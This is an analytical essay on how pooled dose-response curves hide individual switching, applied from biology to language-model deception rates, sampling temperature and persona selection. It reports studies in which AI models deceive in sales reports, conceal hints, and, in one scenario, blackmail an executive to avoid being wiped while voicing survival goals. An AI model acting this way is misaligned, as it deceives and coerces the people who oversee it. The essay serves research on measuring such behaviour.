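A proportional loss that shrinks with time is typical of a *power function*, in which the quantity remembered depends on time raised to a fixed negative power. For some distributions of forgetting rates, the average is exactly of this kind. If individuals remember e^(−λt) after time *t*, and their rates λ follow a gamma distribution with shape *a* and scale *b*, the average is

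(1 + bt)^(−a)

*How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) works through several such distributions and finds that averaged exponentials tend towards power functions, while averaged power functions tend towards a third form. Researchers had long disagreed about whether learning follows a power function or an exponential one. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* suggests that both sides may be right, with power functions describing groups and exponentials describing individuals. This explanation requires individuals' rates to differ considerably. If one person forgets 20% a day and the other 25%, the average amount they remember falls by 22.5% on the first day and 22.3% on the fourth, which almost any experiment would record as a constant rate.

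Deception-rate curves generally belong with the exponentials because a threshold is inside a step or logistic function rather than multiplying it. The normal curves in the formula with *s* and τ are an exception because their thresholds are also normally distributed.

Taking a geometric mean at each point keeps exponential curves exponential, but it would be useless for deception rates, because a single context with a rate of 0% would make the average zero. Fitting each individual separately isn't always safe either, since one individual supplies much less data than a group. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) treats the choice between averaging and individual fits as a trade-off between two kinds of error.

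### Frog eggs that switch completely

Biologists can often measure the state of a single cell directly. A frog egg cell, or *oocyte*, matures when it receives enough of the hormone progesterone. The dose can take any value, but an oocyte can't stay half mature. James Ferrell and Eric Machleder (1998) wanted to know where in the cell the graded signal becomes all-or-nothing. They suspected a chain of enzymes ending in MAPK, and measured how much of its MAPK each oocyte had activated. Swain Lab's *Positive feedback and bistability in MAP kinase pathways generates memory*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces their paper.

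Biologists describe the steepness of such a response with the *Hill coefficient*, *n*, in the formula

response = dⁿ / (Kⁿ + dⁿ)

where *d* is the dose and *K* is the dose that produces half the maximum response. To raise the response from 10% to 90% of the maximum, an experimenter must multiply the dose by 81^(1/n). That is an 81-fold increase if *n* = 1, about a fourfold one if *n* = 3, and only an 11% increase if *n* = 42. Haemoglobin binding oxygen, the standard example of a fairly steep response, has a coefficient of about 2.8.

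Ferrell and Machleder first measured groups of 11 to 39 oocytes and found a gradual rise in MAPK activation, with a Hill coefficient of about 1. This could mean either that each oocyte responds gradually or that oocytes switch at different doses, so they examined 190 treated oocytes one at a time. Every one had activated either more than 90% or less than 10% of its MAPK. They calculated a Hill coefficient of at least 42 for the individual oocyte.

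The calculation uses the share of oocytes that are partly activated, meaning between 10% and 90%. Suppose the thresholds vary just enough for perfect switches to give a pooled Hill coefficient of 1. At the dose that activates half the oocytes, 80% would be partly activated if each oocyte had a coefficient of 1, 22% if each had a coefficient of 5, and under 3% if each had a coefficient of 42.

They then bypassed the hormone by injecting oocytes with Mos, a protein near the start of the enzyme chain. This time only one of 89 oocytes had an intermediate level.

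| Hill coefficient | Pooled oocytes | Single oocytes |
|---|---|---|
| Progesterone | about 1 | at least 42 |
| Injected Mos | about 5 | about 35 |

Single oocytes switch about equally abruptly in response to progesterone and injected Mos, but their thresholds vary much more for progesterone, which makes its pooled curve much less steep. A Hill curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the dose, so the slope formula for logistic regression gives a rough estimate of the spread in thresholds. By this estimate, a typical oocyte's threshold differs from the median by a factor of about 5.5 for progesterone and 1.4 for Mos. Most of the variation between oocytes therefore seems to arise in the steps between progesterone and Mos.

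By studying single oocytes, Ferrell and Machleder also traced the switch to a feedback loop. Active MAPK makes the cell accumulate more Mos, which activates more MAPK, so a half-activated oocyte soon moves to one extreme or the other. When they blocked this feedback with a drug that stops cells from making proteins, many oocytes settled at intermediate levels, and the single-cell coefficient fell to about 3.

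### Different populations behind the same pooled curve

Graded and all-or-nothing responses can occur in the same tissue. Porpiglia, Hidalgo and colleagues (2012), in *Stat5 Signaling Specifies Basal versus Stress Erythropoietic Responses*, studied the mouse cells that develop into red blood cells. The hormone erythropoietin activates the protein Stat5 in these cells, and average activation rises gradually with the dose in both younger and more mature cells. The team measured how many cells responded and how strongly those cells responded. Both measures rose with the dose in the younger cells, but in the more mature cells the number responding rose while the strength of each response hardly changed. The team concluded that the more mature cells have an on-off switch.

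Porpiglia and colleagues use hypothetical populations to show how a pooled curve can hide all-or-nothing responses in individual cells. When the cells' thresholds vary widely, the pooled curve has a Hill coefficient of 1, the same as for a population of cells that respond gradually.

In *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally*, Kinnunen, Humphries and colleagues (2024) studied responses to drugs that reduce the activity of a cancer-related enzyme. They simulated four populations of 1,000 cells: one in which the cells were much alike, one in which they varied widely, one with two clusters of thresholds, and one with a small group of cells that resisted the drug. The four pooled curves were practically indistinguishable. In another simulation, most cells had steep curves, and the steepness of the pooled curve matched that of fewer than 5%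 of the cells.

The four populations were easy to tell apart when the team measured the percentage of cells at each dose whose activity had fallen below 60% of its starting level. Because of the resistant group, for example, that percentage never reached 100%. This method requires a measurement from each cell, so the team exposed living breast cancer cells to increasing doses and tracked each cell under a microscope. About 10% of the cells needed more than ten times the dose estimated from the pooled curve, so they might survive a treatment that seems adequate on average.

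### Graded cells that look like switches

The opposite mistake is to conclude that individuals respond all-or-nothing because they fall into two separate groups. Birtwistle, Rauch and colleagues (2012), in *Emergence of bimodal cell population responses*, exposed human cells to a growth factor and measured the activity of the enzyme ERK in 10,000 cells at each dose. After five minutes the cells formed two clear groups, one with ERK inactive and one with it active, and higher doses moved cells from the first group to the second. Biologists usually take such a pattern as a sign that each cell responds all-or-nothing.

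The team then simulated three versions of the chain of reactions that activates ERK. In two of them, each cell responded like a switch. In the third, active ERK dampened its own activation, so each cell responded gradually. When the simulations included the variation in relevant protein levels found among real cells, all three versions produced two groups of cells.

A cell shows almost no activity at doses far below its threshold and is close to its maximum at doses far above it. If the thresholds of different cells span a much wider range of doses than the range over which a single cell's activity rises, few cells will be partly active at any given dose.

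Only the graded version also reproduced the active group's average activity, which increased with the dose at early times and later declined. Birtwistle and colleagues prefer this version but don't rule out the others, because rare settings of the switch-like models might also match the data.

Dobrzyński and colleagues later worked out when the two groups appear. Suppose that every cell has Hill coefficient *H* and that the natural logarithms of the thresholds are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. At the dose equal to the median threshold, the cells form two peaks if

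Hσ > √2

A cell's response can be written as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where *z* is *H* times the difference between the log dose and the cell's log threshold. Across cells, *z* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *Hσ*. Near a half-maximal response, where *z* is small, the logarithm of the density of responses has a slope of about *z*(1/2 − 1/(*Hσ*)²). The bracket is positive exactly when (*Hσ*)² is greater than 2. The density then rises on both sides of the midpoint, so fewer cells have a response of 50% than responses slightly above or below it. Even cells with *H* = 1, which need an 81-fold increase in dose to go from a 10% to a 90% response, meet this condition if their thresholds typically differ from the median by a factor of more than about 4.

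Witmond, Keizer and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic hydrogen peroxide levels reveal a rate-dependent sensitivity in B-cell lymphoma signaling*, applied the method of Dobrzyński and colleagues to three proteins in cancer cells. Multiplying the steepness by the threshold spread gives about 1.1 for the first protein, 1.6 for the second and 2.3 for the third, compared with a cutoff of √2 (about 1.41). The second and third did respond more like switches, while the first mostly shifted gradually, although its responses sometimes formed two groups. However, Witmond and colleagues took the steepness values (Hill coefficients) from pooled curves, which are flatter than the curves of individual cells whenever thresholds vary. The products may therefore be too low, which could explain why the first protein sometimes showed two groups.

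In the normal model, the deception rates of different contexts at a fixed dose similarly pile up near 0% and 100% whenever the between-context spread τ is larger than the within-context width *s*. With *s* = 1 and τ = 2, for example, every context responds gradually, yet at a dose equal to the median threshold, 52% of contexts have a rate below 10% or above 90%. Finding two groups at one dose therefore shows that the contexts differ a lot compared with the width of their curves, but measuring that width requires testing more doses.

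### Training runs that succeed or fail

As language models grow, their average prediction error falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed the *quantization model* of neural scaling to explain both patterns. They suggested that a model acquires many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the overall error falls smoothly because it combines many small jumps.

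More recent experiments compare *training runs* that use the same design and data but start from different random numbers, set by a *seed*. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't see how much the seed matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not.

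As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. Someone who trained only one model per size could therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the random seeds. The share of successful runs changed abruptly only when the models went from two layers to three, and Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum depth for learning the method.

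They found similar clusters in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last layers to random values 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. A model three times as large reached that score in every run with only 10% exam questions.

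In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements into questions, and the test sentences distinguished the correct rule from a simpler, incorrect one. Models with three layers formed a single group with an accuracy of around 70%, so a typical run applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and the rest scored close to 0%, so nearly every run had settled on one of the rules. An average of 70% would describe the three-layer models well, but hardly any six-layer model would score near it.

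On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as models became wider, even though the accuracy of successful runs rose throughout. The dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded, which the average hid.

Earlier critics had argued that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, gradual improvement on each digit can look like a leap. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, and still found clusters. The same objection applies to deception experiments, because the judge's label is usually all-or-nothing. If a model's sales reports become slightly more misleading with each increase in pressure, the label could still jump from "honest" to "deceptive" at a single level.

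These runs differ from the oocytes in that no run has a threshold size of its own. An oocyte has a threshold dose because an experimenter could, in principle, give the same cell a higher dose. A small model and a large one are different individuals even when trained with the same seed, since their starting weights have no meaningful relation to each other. Model size still changes the probability that a run succeeds.

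Following a single run through training gives an individual curve. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined saved copies of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8 again, and had to supply the final 9. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low for most of the training before a run learned the task, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

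The jumps coincided with changes in the model's *attention heads*, components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. To test whether these changes caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the gain. The experiments covered only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, so larger models may acquire complex behaviour differently.

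Baherwani and colleagues deliberately used a single prompt per task in their main analysis. When they tried several examples of the same task, a model learned to solve them at different points in training, so averaging over the examples would have spread an abrupt change over many steps.

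## Repeated samples from one fixed prompt

A single sample is the smallest unit that could count as a responder. The judge labels each sample either deceptive or honest, so every sample is all-or-nothing, even if the model's tendency to deceive is gradual.

### From probabilities to one output

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token it could write next, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

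P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

Here *T* is the *temperature*, which the experimenter sets. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and as *T* approaches zero the software always picks the top one. At any other temperature, it lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and outputs the token whose segment contains that number. A seed fixes the series of random numbers, so the same prompt, seed and software normally give the same output.

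Suppose that deception in the sales report depends on a single token, because the model writes that the company either "met" or "missed" its target. If the score for "met" exceeds the score for "missed" by β(*d* − θ), the deception rate is

p(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(d − θ)/T))

The steepness of this curve is β/*T*. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes it 1.43 times as steep, and at a temperature of zero it becomes a step function. The within-context width *s* therefore depends partly on the sampling temperature, which is not a property of the model.

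Many experimenters also use *top-p sampling*, which discards unlikely tokens. With a cutoff of 0.8, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 80%. If "met" has a probability of 85%, it is the only token kept, so the software never writes "missed" and the deception rate becomes 100%.

A real report has hundreds of tokens and can mislead in many ways, so a formula this simple doesn't describe it. But at temperature zero, the rate in every context is still 0% or 100%, apart from small numerical differences between runs. A step measured at that setting could come from a model that gives one answer only slightly more probability than the other.

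### Rewriting a gradual curve as steps

The construction that turned a pooled curve into a population of abruptly switching contexts also works for the samples of a single context. Let *p*(*d*) be a per-context curve that rises with the dose, give each sample a uniform random number *U* between 0 and 1, and let the sample be deceptive if *U* is at most *p*(*d*). If *U* stays fixed while the dose rises, the sample has a threshold:

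θ(U) = the lowest dose d at which p(d) ≥ U

If the deception rate is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at doses 3, 4, 5 and 6, a sample with *U* = 0.47 switches at dose 5 and one with *U* = 0.25 switches at dose 4. Every sample is now a step responder, even if the curve for the context is gradual.

An experimenter can check such a description for contexts by running each one at every dose, but not for samples, because each sample exists at only one dose. Running the prompt again at level 5 produces a new output, and nobody can observe what the old output would have been under more pressure.

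Other assumptions about that unobserved output fit the data equally well. The next table compares two of them for doses 4 and 5, where the deception rates are 30% and 60%.

| Share of runs (%) | Same U at both doses | New U at each dose |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive at both doses | 30 | 18 |
| Deceptive only at dose 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Deceptive only at dose 5 | 30 | 42 |
| Honest at both doses | 40 | 28 |

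Both columns give deception rates of 30% at the lower dose and 60% at the higher one. In the right-hand column, 12% of runs are deceptive only at the lower dose, so these runs have no threshold.

An experimenter can run the same seed at both doses and compare the outputs, but the result depends on the sampling software. One program might order the tokens alphabetically and another by probability, while a third might add random noise to each token's score and take the highest total. All three produce each output with the same probability, but at a given dose they can produce different outputs from the same seed. Any threshold found this way would therefore depend on the program as well as the model. A seed might also have no threshold, because changing one early word changes the options for every later random draw.

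The thresholds of samples therefore contain no information about the model beyond *p*(*d*). They would be informative only if something observable early in a run predicted its outcome. Suppose half the runs at dose 4 begin by stressing how much the team needs a good quarter, and 58% of these end in deception, compared with 2% of the others. The average is still 30%, but an observer can sort the runs into two kinds before they finish and measure how each kind responds to the dose. Runs might also be sorted this way by the persona the model adopts in its opening sentences.

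### When a run becomes settled

To find out how far a run is settled, researchers can stop it partway, let the model continue many times from that point, and count the outcomes. Let *V* be the probability of a deceptive ending given the text so far. At the start of every run *V* equals *p*, the deception rate for that prompt, and at the end it is 0 or 1. Its average over all runs remains *p* at every point in between, while its spread grows:

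p(1 − p) = variance of V across runs + average of V(1 − V)

The first term on the right is the variation in outcomes that the text so far accounts for, and the second is the variation that remains. In the invented example, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21 and the variance of *V* after the opening is 0.28², or about 0.078, so the opening accounts for about 37% of the variation.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) applies this method to a mathematics problem, with a correct answer as the outcome. The researchers drew 16 continuations at each of 128 line breaks in one solution. The estimated probability of success moved by at least 25 percentage points at eight of the breaks, and it stayed at 100% in the last part of the solution. Some of the eight moves may be noise, because the difference between two neighbouring estimates, each based on 16 continuations, has a standard error of up to 18 points.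 The wording was still quite random in the last part of the solution, even though the outcome no longer changed. The researchers also used a method that looks for places where the model is unsure of its next token, and six of the ten places it found were in that part.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied blackmail in a similar way in *Thought Branches*. In their scenario, an AI email assistant learns that its company will wipe it at five o'clock and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. The team took 20 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it acts) that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and drew 100 continuations for each sentence. A judge sorted the responses into six categories, which separated blackmail from deception, such as faking a security alert.

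The team measured a sentence's effect by comparing outcomes with the sentence to outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place. By this measure, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important, partly because models often returned to a deleted idea a few sentences later. So the team resampled repeatedly and looked only at continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. By Pinsker's inequality, divergences this small imply an average change in the blackmail rate of at most 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive and threatening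 exposure, had clearly larger effects.

Added sentences could change the outcome much more. Macar and colleagues inserted expressions of doubt, ethical questions and similar thoughts into the traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had effects close to zero. When the inserted sentence was one the model had produced at that point during resampling, the blackmail rate fell by up to 100% in some cases. Many of these runs could therefore still have ended without blackmail when the sentence was inserted. But the team selected only traces that ended in blackmail, so the experiment can't show how often an early sentence decides the outcome across all runs.

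Another of their experiments does show an outcome building up. The team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they found a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, drawing 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations with the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more of the trace, with no jump at any single sentence. An observer could not sort runs like these into two kinds early on.

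A method that takes less compute is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer at once. Yuan and colleagues did this with their honesty dilemmas, in cases where reasoning had changed the model's answer. The forced answer typically stopped changing long before the reasoning ended, though later in runs that ended by recommending deception. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found different timing in a model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model's belief about the opponent's strategy settled at a median of between 29% and 88% of the way through the trace, depending on the opponent, but its choice of action settled only at 98%. A forced answer is weaker evidence than a set of continuations, because a model that would answer "honest" now might still change its answer if it kept reasoning.

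Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a reader can predict a deceptive recommendation. They cut reasoning traces just before the model revealed its choice and asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to predict it. The predictions were right for about 97% of the traces that ended honestly and 53% of those that ended in deception. Gemini predicted deception for only 3% of the honest traces, and the sample contained equal numbers of both kinds, so about 95% of its predictions of deception were correct. Roughly half of the deceptive runs were therefore recognisable before the end, although the team describes the 53% figure as no better than chance. However, Gemini also saw the dilemma, so it may have recognised the kind of dilemma that tends to produce deception rather than anything particular to the run.

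### Why deceptive answers flip more often

Yuan and colleagues sampled five reasoning traces for each dilemma and found that initially deceptive recommendations often became honest on resampling, while honest ones rarely became deceptive. Rewording the dilemma had the same effect. The team concludes that deception is *metastable*, meaning that small disturbances easily push the model back to honesty.

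For resampling, this imbalance arises because honest answers are more common. Two samples from the same prompt are interchangeable, so a deceptive answer followed by an honest one must be as frequent as the reverse. If 80% of all answers are honest, a deceptive answer must be four times as likely to flip as an honest one, whatever happens inside the model. A step responder would give the same answer every time, so frequent flips mean that many dilemmas have a deception rate well away from both 0% and 100%.

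This arithmetic doesn't explain other results in the study. The team selected equal numbers of traces in which reasoning had changed the answer in each direction, and tracked the forced answers sentence by sentence. In a small Gemma model, stretches of honest answers were longer than stretches of deceptive ones. The team also blended the internal states of pairs of runs that had ended with the same choice, in varying proportions. In a larger Gemma model, the probability of that choice stayed above 50% along all 192 paths between honest runs, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive runs. In the smallest Gemma and Qwen models tested, it stayed above 50% along every path of both kinds, so the fragility of deceptive states seems to vary between models.

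The team found that models recommend honesty less readily when being honest means losing more, and this finding doesn't depend on repeated sampling. When the Gemma models had to answer immediately, the team read the probability of each option directly from their output scores. For one dilemma in one wording, these probabilities form a per-context curve. The order of the options is also part of the context, because the models tended to favour whichever option came last.

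### How steep the curve is when the task stays fixed

Two studies with finer doses give an idea of how abruptly models can respond within one kind of task, although neither measures deception. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, designed a game in which a model can either earn a reward for itself or pay to reveal a hazard that threatens its partner. In the most controlled version the partner follows a script, and the model's own net gain from paying is

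m = α − 0.35 − k

where α is its share of the team's reward and *k* is the price of the query. Paying always helps the team, but it benefits the model itself only if *m* is positive. The next table shows how often five models paid when *m* was just below zero, at zero, and just above it.

| Query rate (%) | m = −0.05 | m = 0 | m = +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
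| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rises from 0% to 100% as *m* increases by only 0.1, within a tested range of −0.75 to 0.65. Each of these two rates pools 405 decisions, 45 at each of nine query prices. The Markov bound implies that when the pooled rate is 0% or 100%, the rate at every price is close to the same value, so the switch must be similarly abrupt at all nine prices.

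The 68.9% at the boundary is harder to interpret, because Sol might have always paid at some prices and never at others. Malenfant also estimates, for each price, the value of α at which Sol pays half the time. If these estimates come from straight lines drawn between neighbouring points, the query rates at the boundary were between 56% and 83% for the nine prices, so Sol's choices were mixed at every price when both options had equal payoffs. But the 45 decisions at each price come from different episodes of the game, so Sol might still give the same answer every time a given episode was repeated.

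The task may explain much of this abruptness. The prompt specifies the payoffs, and when asked which option paid more, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. The better-paying option changes at exactly *m* = 0, whereas a manager's threat to close a department gives the model nothing as definite to calculate. Claude Opus 4.8 also responded much more gradually when two copies of it played the whole game without a script. Its query rate fell from 100% when queries were free to 45.6% at a price of 0.30 and 13.3% at 0.40.

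Opus also had no single threshold in the scripted version. It paid in 14.8% of decisions just below the boundary but in 46.3% of all decisions with a negative *m*, so it paid more often when paying cost it more. In some of its written explanations, it gave priority to protecting the partner. The seed argument requires a rising curve, so it does not apply to a response like this.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared a step with a logistic curve. They asked models 1,880 questions about whether it would be wise to use a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 according to how much closer it brings the situation to normal. The team focused on 21 models and tested how well each curve predicted answers about situations left out of the fitting. In the median case, the logistic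 curve's advantage was equivalent to giving the model's actual answer only about 1% more probability, and the advantage was reliable for only three models.

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rate of "yes" (%) | 14 | 17 | 13 | 40 | 43 | 52 | 46 |

These rates change abruptly, but from about 15% to a little under half rather than from never to always. The change also separates two kinds of question. Nearly all the questions with negative scores involve a tool that makes the problem worse, while those at zero involve one that works in the right direction but overshoots. Within each group, the size of the score hardly affects the rate.

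Each rate is pooled over many questions, and in the main experiment a model answered each question only once, so a rate near one half doesn't show whether the model's answer to a given question would vary or stay the same if the question were repeated. Dong and colleagues ran nine of their models a second time with a new seed, and the answers matched on 93% to 100% of the questions. If all questions with the same score had shared that score's average rate, a typical model's two runs would have matched on only about 60%. Most of the variation is therefore between questions rather than between samples of the same question.

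The sampling settings contributed to this consistency. The team used a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p cutoff of 0.8. Under these settings, a model that gives "yes" or "no" a probability above about 73% always chooses that answer. The models' underlying probabilities may therefore have been much more gradual than their answers.

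## Personas as the hidden responders

Even if its prompt never changes, the sales agent may write some reports as the careful accountant and others as the eager salesman. Let *x* be everything the model receives, including the dose, *y* a response and *c* a persona. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x), summed over all personas c

where p(c|x) is the probability that the model enacts persona *c* in a run, and p(y|c) is the probability that this persona gives response *y*.

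In this formula, the dose affects only which persona appears. A persona might also react to the dose, like an employee who lies only when her job is at risk. In that case, p(y|c) becomes p(y|c, x). More pressure can therefore raise the deception rate either by pushing personas past their thresholds or by making a deceptive persona more likely.

### Thresholds or selection

In the next table, both mechanisms produce a deception rate of 30% at dose 4 and 60% at dose 5. Under the threshold mechanism, three personas write fixed shares of the reports, and one of them, a loyal deputy, switches to deception at dose 5. Under the selection mechanism, the accountant never deceives and the salesman always does, but the salesman writes a larger share of the reports at dose 5.

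| Mechanism | Persona | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Accountant | 40% of runs, honest | 40% of runs, honest |
| Thresholds | Deputy | 30% of runs, honest | 30% of runs, deceptive |
| Thresholds | Salesman | 30% of runs, deceptive | 30% of runs, deceptive |
| Selection | Accountant | 70% of runs, honest | 40% of runs, honest |
| Selection | Salesman | 30% of runs, deceptive | 60% of runs, deceptive |

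Selection can produce a full S-shaped curve with only two personas. Suppose the salesman writes one report in a hundred when there is no pressure, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each extra level of pressure multiplies these odds by *e*, about 2.72, because messages with more pressure are that much more typical of stories in which an assistant misleads people. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the salesman at pressure level *d* are −ln 99 + *d*, or about *d* − 4.6.

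| Dose | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate (%) | 1.0 | 6.9 | 16.9 | 35.5 | 60.0 | 80.3 | 96.8 | 99.6 |

The rate passes one half at a dose of 4.6. The curve is exactly logistic, but it doesn't come from a spread of thresholds, because neither persona reacts to the dose. Many personas with fixed shares would give the same curve if their thresholds followed a logistic distribution centred on 4.6.

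Real personas would probably be less extreme. If the accountant deceives in 5% of runs and the salesman in 80%, the curve starts at 5.8%, reaches 42.5% at dose 4.6 and levels off at 80%. Under selection, the ends of a curve therefore reflect how often each persona deceives, while the part between them reflects how often each persona appears.

Making dishonest personas rare limits deception more if their shares are fixed than if pressure selects for them. Suppose training cuts them from one run in a hundred to one in ten thousand when there is no pressure. With fixed shares, no amount of pressure can then raise the deception rate above 0.01%. With selection, the training only moves the curve to the right. The deception rate at dose 6 falls from 80.3% to 3.9%, but it still reaches 50% at dose 9.2.

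Running each context separately can't separate these mechanisms, because both operate inside a single context. An experimenter would have to know which persona wrote each report, and could then split the change in the rate into two parts:

change in rate = Σ (average share × change in the persona's rate) + Σ (change in share × average rate of the persona)

In the first table, all 30 points fall in the first sum under the threshold mechanism and in the second sum under selection. Porpiglia and colleagues split the response of mouse cells in a similar way.

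### Examples as evidence for a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a selection model by varying the number of examples in the prompt. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the rest. Before each question, the model saw up to 128 others with the persona's answers.

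The team also varied a second dose. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The team recorded the activations for answers that matched the persona and for answers that did not, and took the difference between the averages. They then added a multiple *m* of this difference to the activations in one layer, a technique called *activation steering*. With *N* examples in the prompt, their equation for the probability *p* of the persona's answer is

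ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant *b* is the log-odds of the persona before any examples or steering. Steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each unit of *m*. The last term comes from the examples. Every example fits the persona and contradicts its opposite, so an ideal reasoner's log-odds would rise by the same amount each time. Language models gain less from each further example, and earlier work had found that their prediction error falls as a power of the number of examples. The team therefore multiplied the evidence from *N* examples by N^(−α).

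The persona becomes more likely than its opposite when the log-odds reach zero, which gives a crossover point of

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of *b* = −4.6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model would cross over after about 21 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would reduce this to about 7, so modest steering can flip a model that has seen ten examples.

The team fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model, then tested the equation on steering strengths left out of the fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average across the five personas, and predicted and measured crossover points correlated at 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results, although the crossover correlation was lower for Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.91. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the overall correlation was again 0.98, and a few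 examples were enough to bring out the persona. Results under very strong steering did not follow this pattern, and the answer probabilities moved towards 50%.

These correlations are good evidence that examples and steering add up in the log-odds, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve. Many of the measured probabilities were close to 100%, which any S-shaped curve would match, and the steering strengths the team left out were close to ones they had used.

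### What the averages leave open

Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model's output rather than sampling answers, so each measurement gives the probability for one question after one sequence of examples, without sampling noise. Such data could show whether the model's response changes abruptly within a single context. However, they wanted to describe "population-level behavior", so they averaged over 100 sequences at each number of examples and fitted the equation to the averages. They note that the equation fits these averages better than it fits the raw data.

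The curve for a single context may therefore be much steeper than the published curves. A model may adopt the persona's answers to some questions more easily than others, so *b* could vary between contexts. If it varied with a standard deviation of 4, the slope formula for logistic regression implies that the fitted constants *a*, *b* and γ would all be about 2.6 times too small. Because all three shrink by the same factor, N* would stay the same. The team could predict the average crossover accurately even if hardly any single context crossed over at that point. To measure how steep the curves for single contexts are, they would need to fix one question and one sequence of examples, add the examples one at a time, and repeat this for many sequences.

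The equation also assumes that a persona always gives its own answer. This makes the probability of the persona equal to the probability of its answer, so the experiment doesn't separately measure which persona is present. A fixed set of personas would fit the data equally well if each switched its answers at some threshold of evidence and steering lowered all the thresholds together.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to prompts that put the model under pressure. Sample answers from a ruthless character are direct evidence about who is speaking, while a manager's threat to close a department is evidence about the manager. The threat could have a large effect on the choice of persona, a small one or none.

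### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah apply similar reasoning to training. In the persona selection model, a language model that has only learned to predict text has many hypotheses about what sort of character the Assistant is. Each later training example raises the probability of the characters who would have responded that way and lowers the probability of the rest. They stress that training leaves a distribution over Assistants rather than one consistent character, so chance and the prompt still affect which Assistant appears in a run. They argue that prompts with many examples can make a model comply with harmful requests because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

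Much of the evidence for personas comes from *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code that the user didn't ask for may also start to express a wish to harm people, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, models learn from the same code without becoming broadly misaligned, because the code is no longer evidence of a malicious author. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states.

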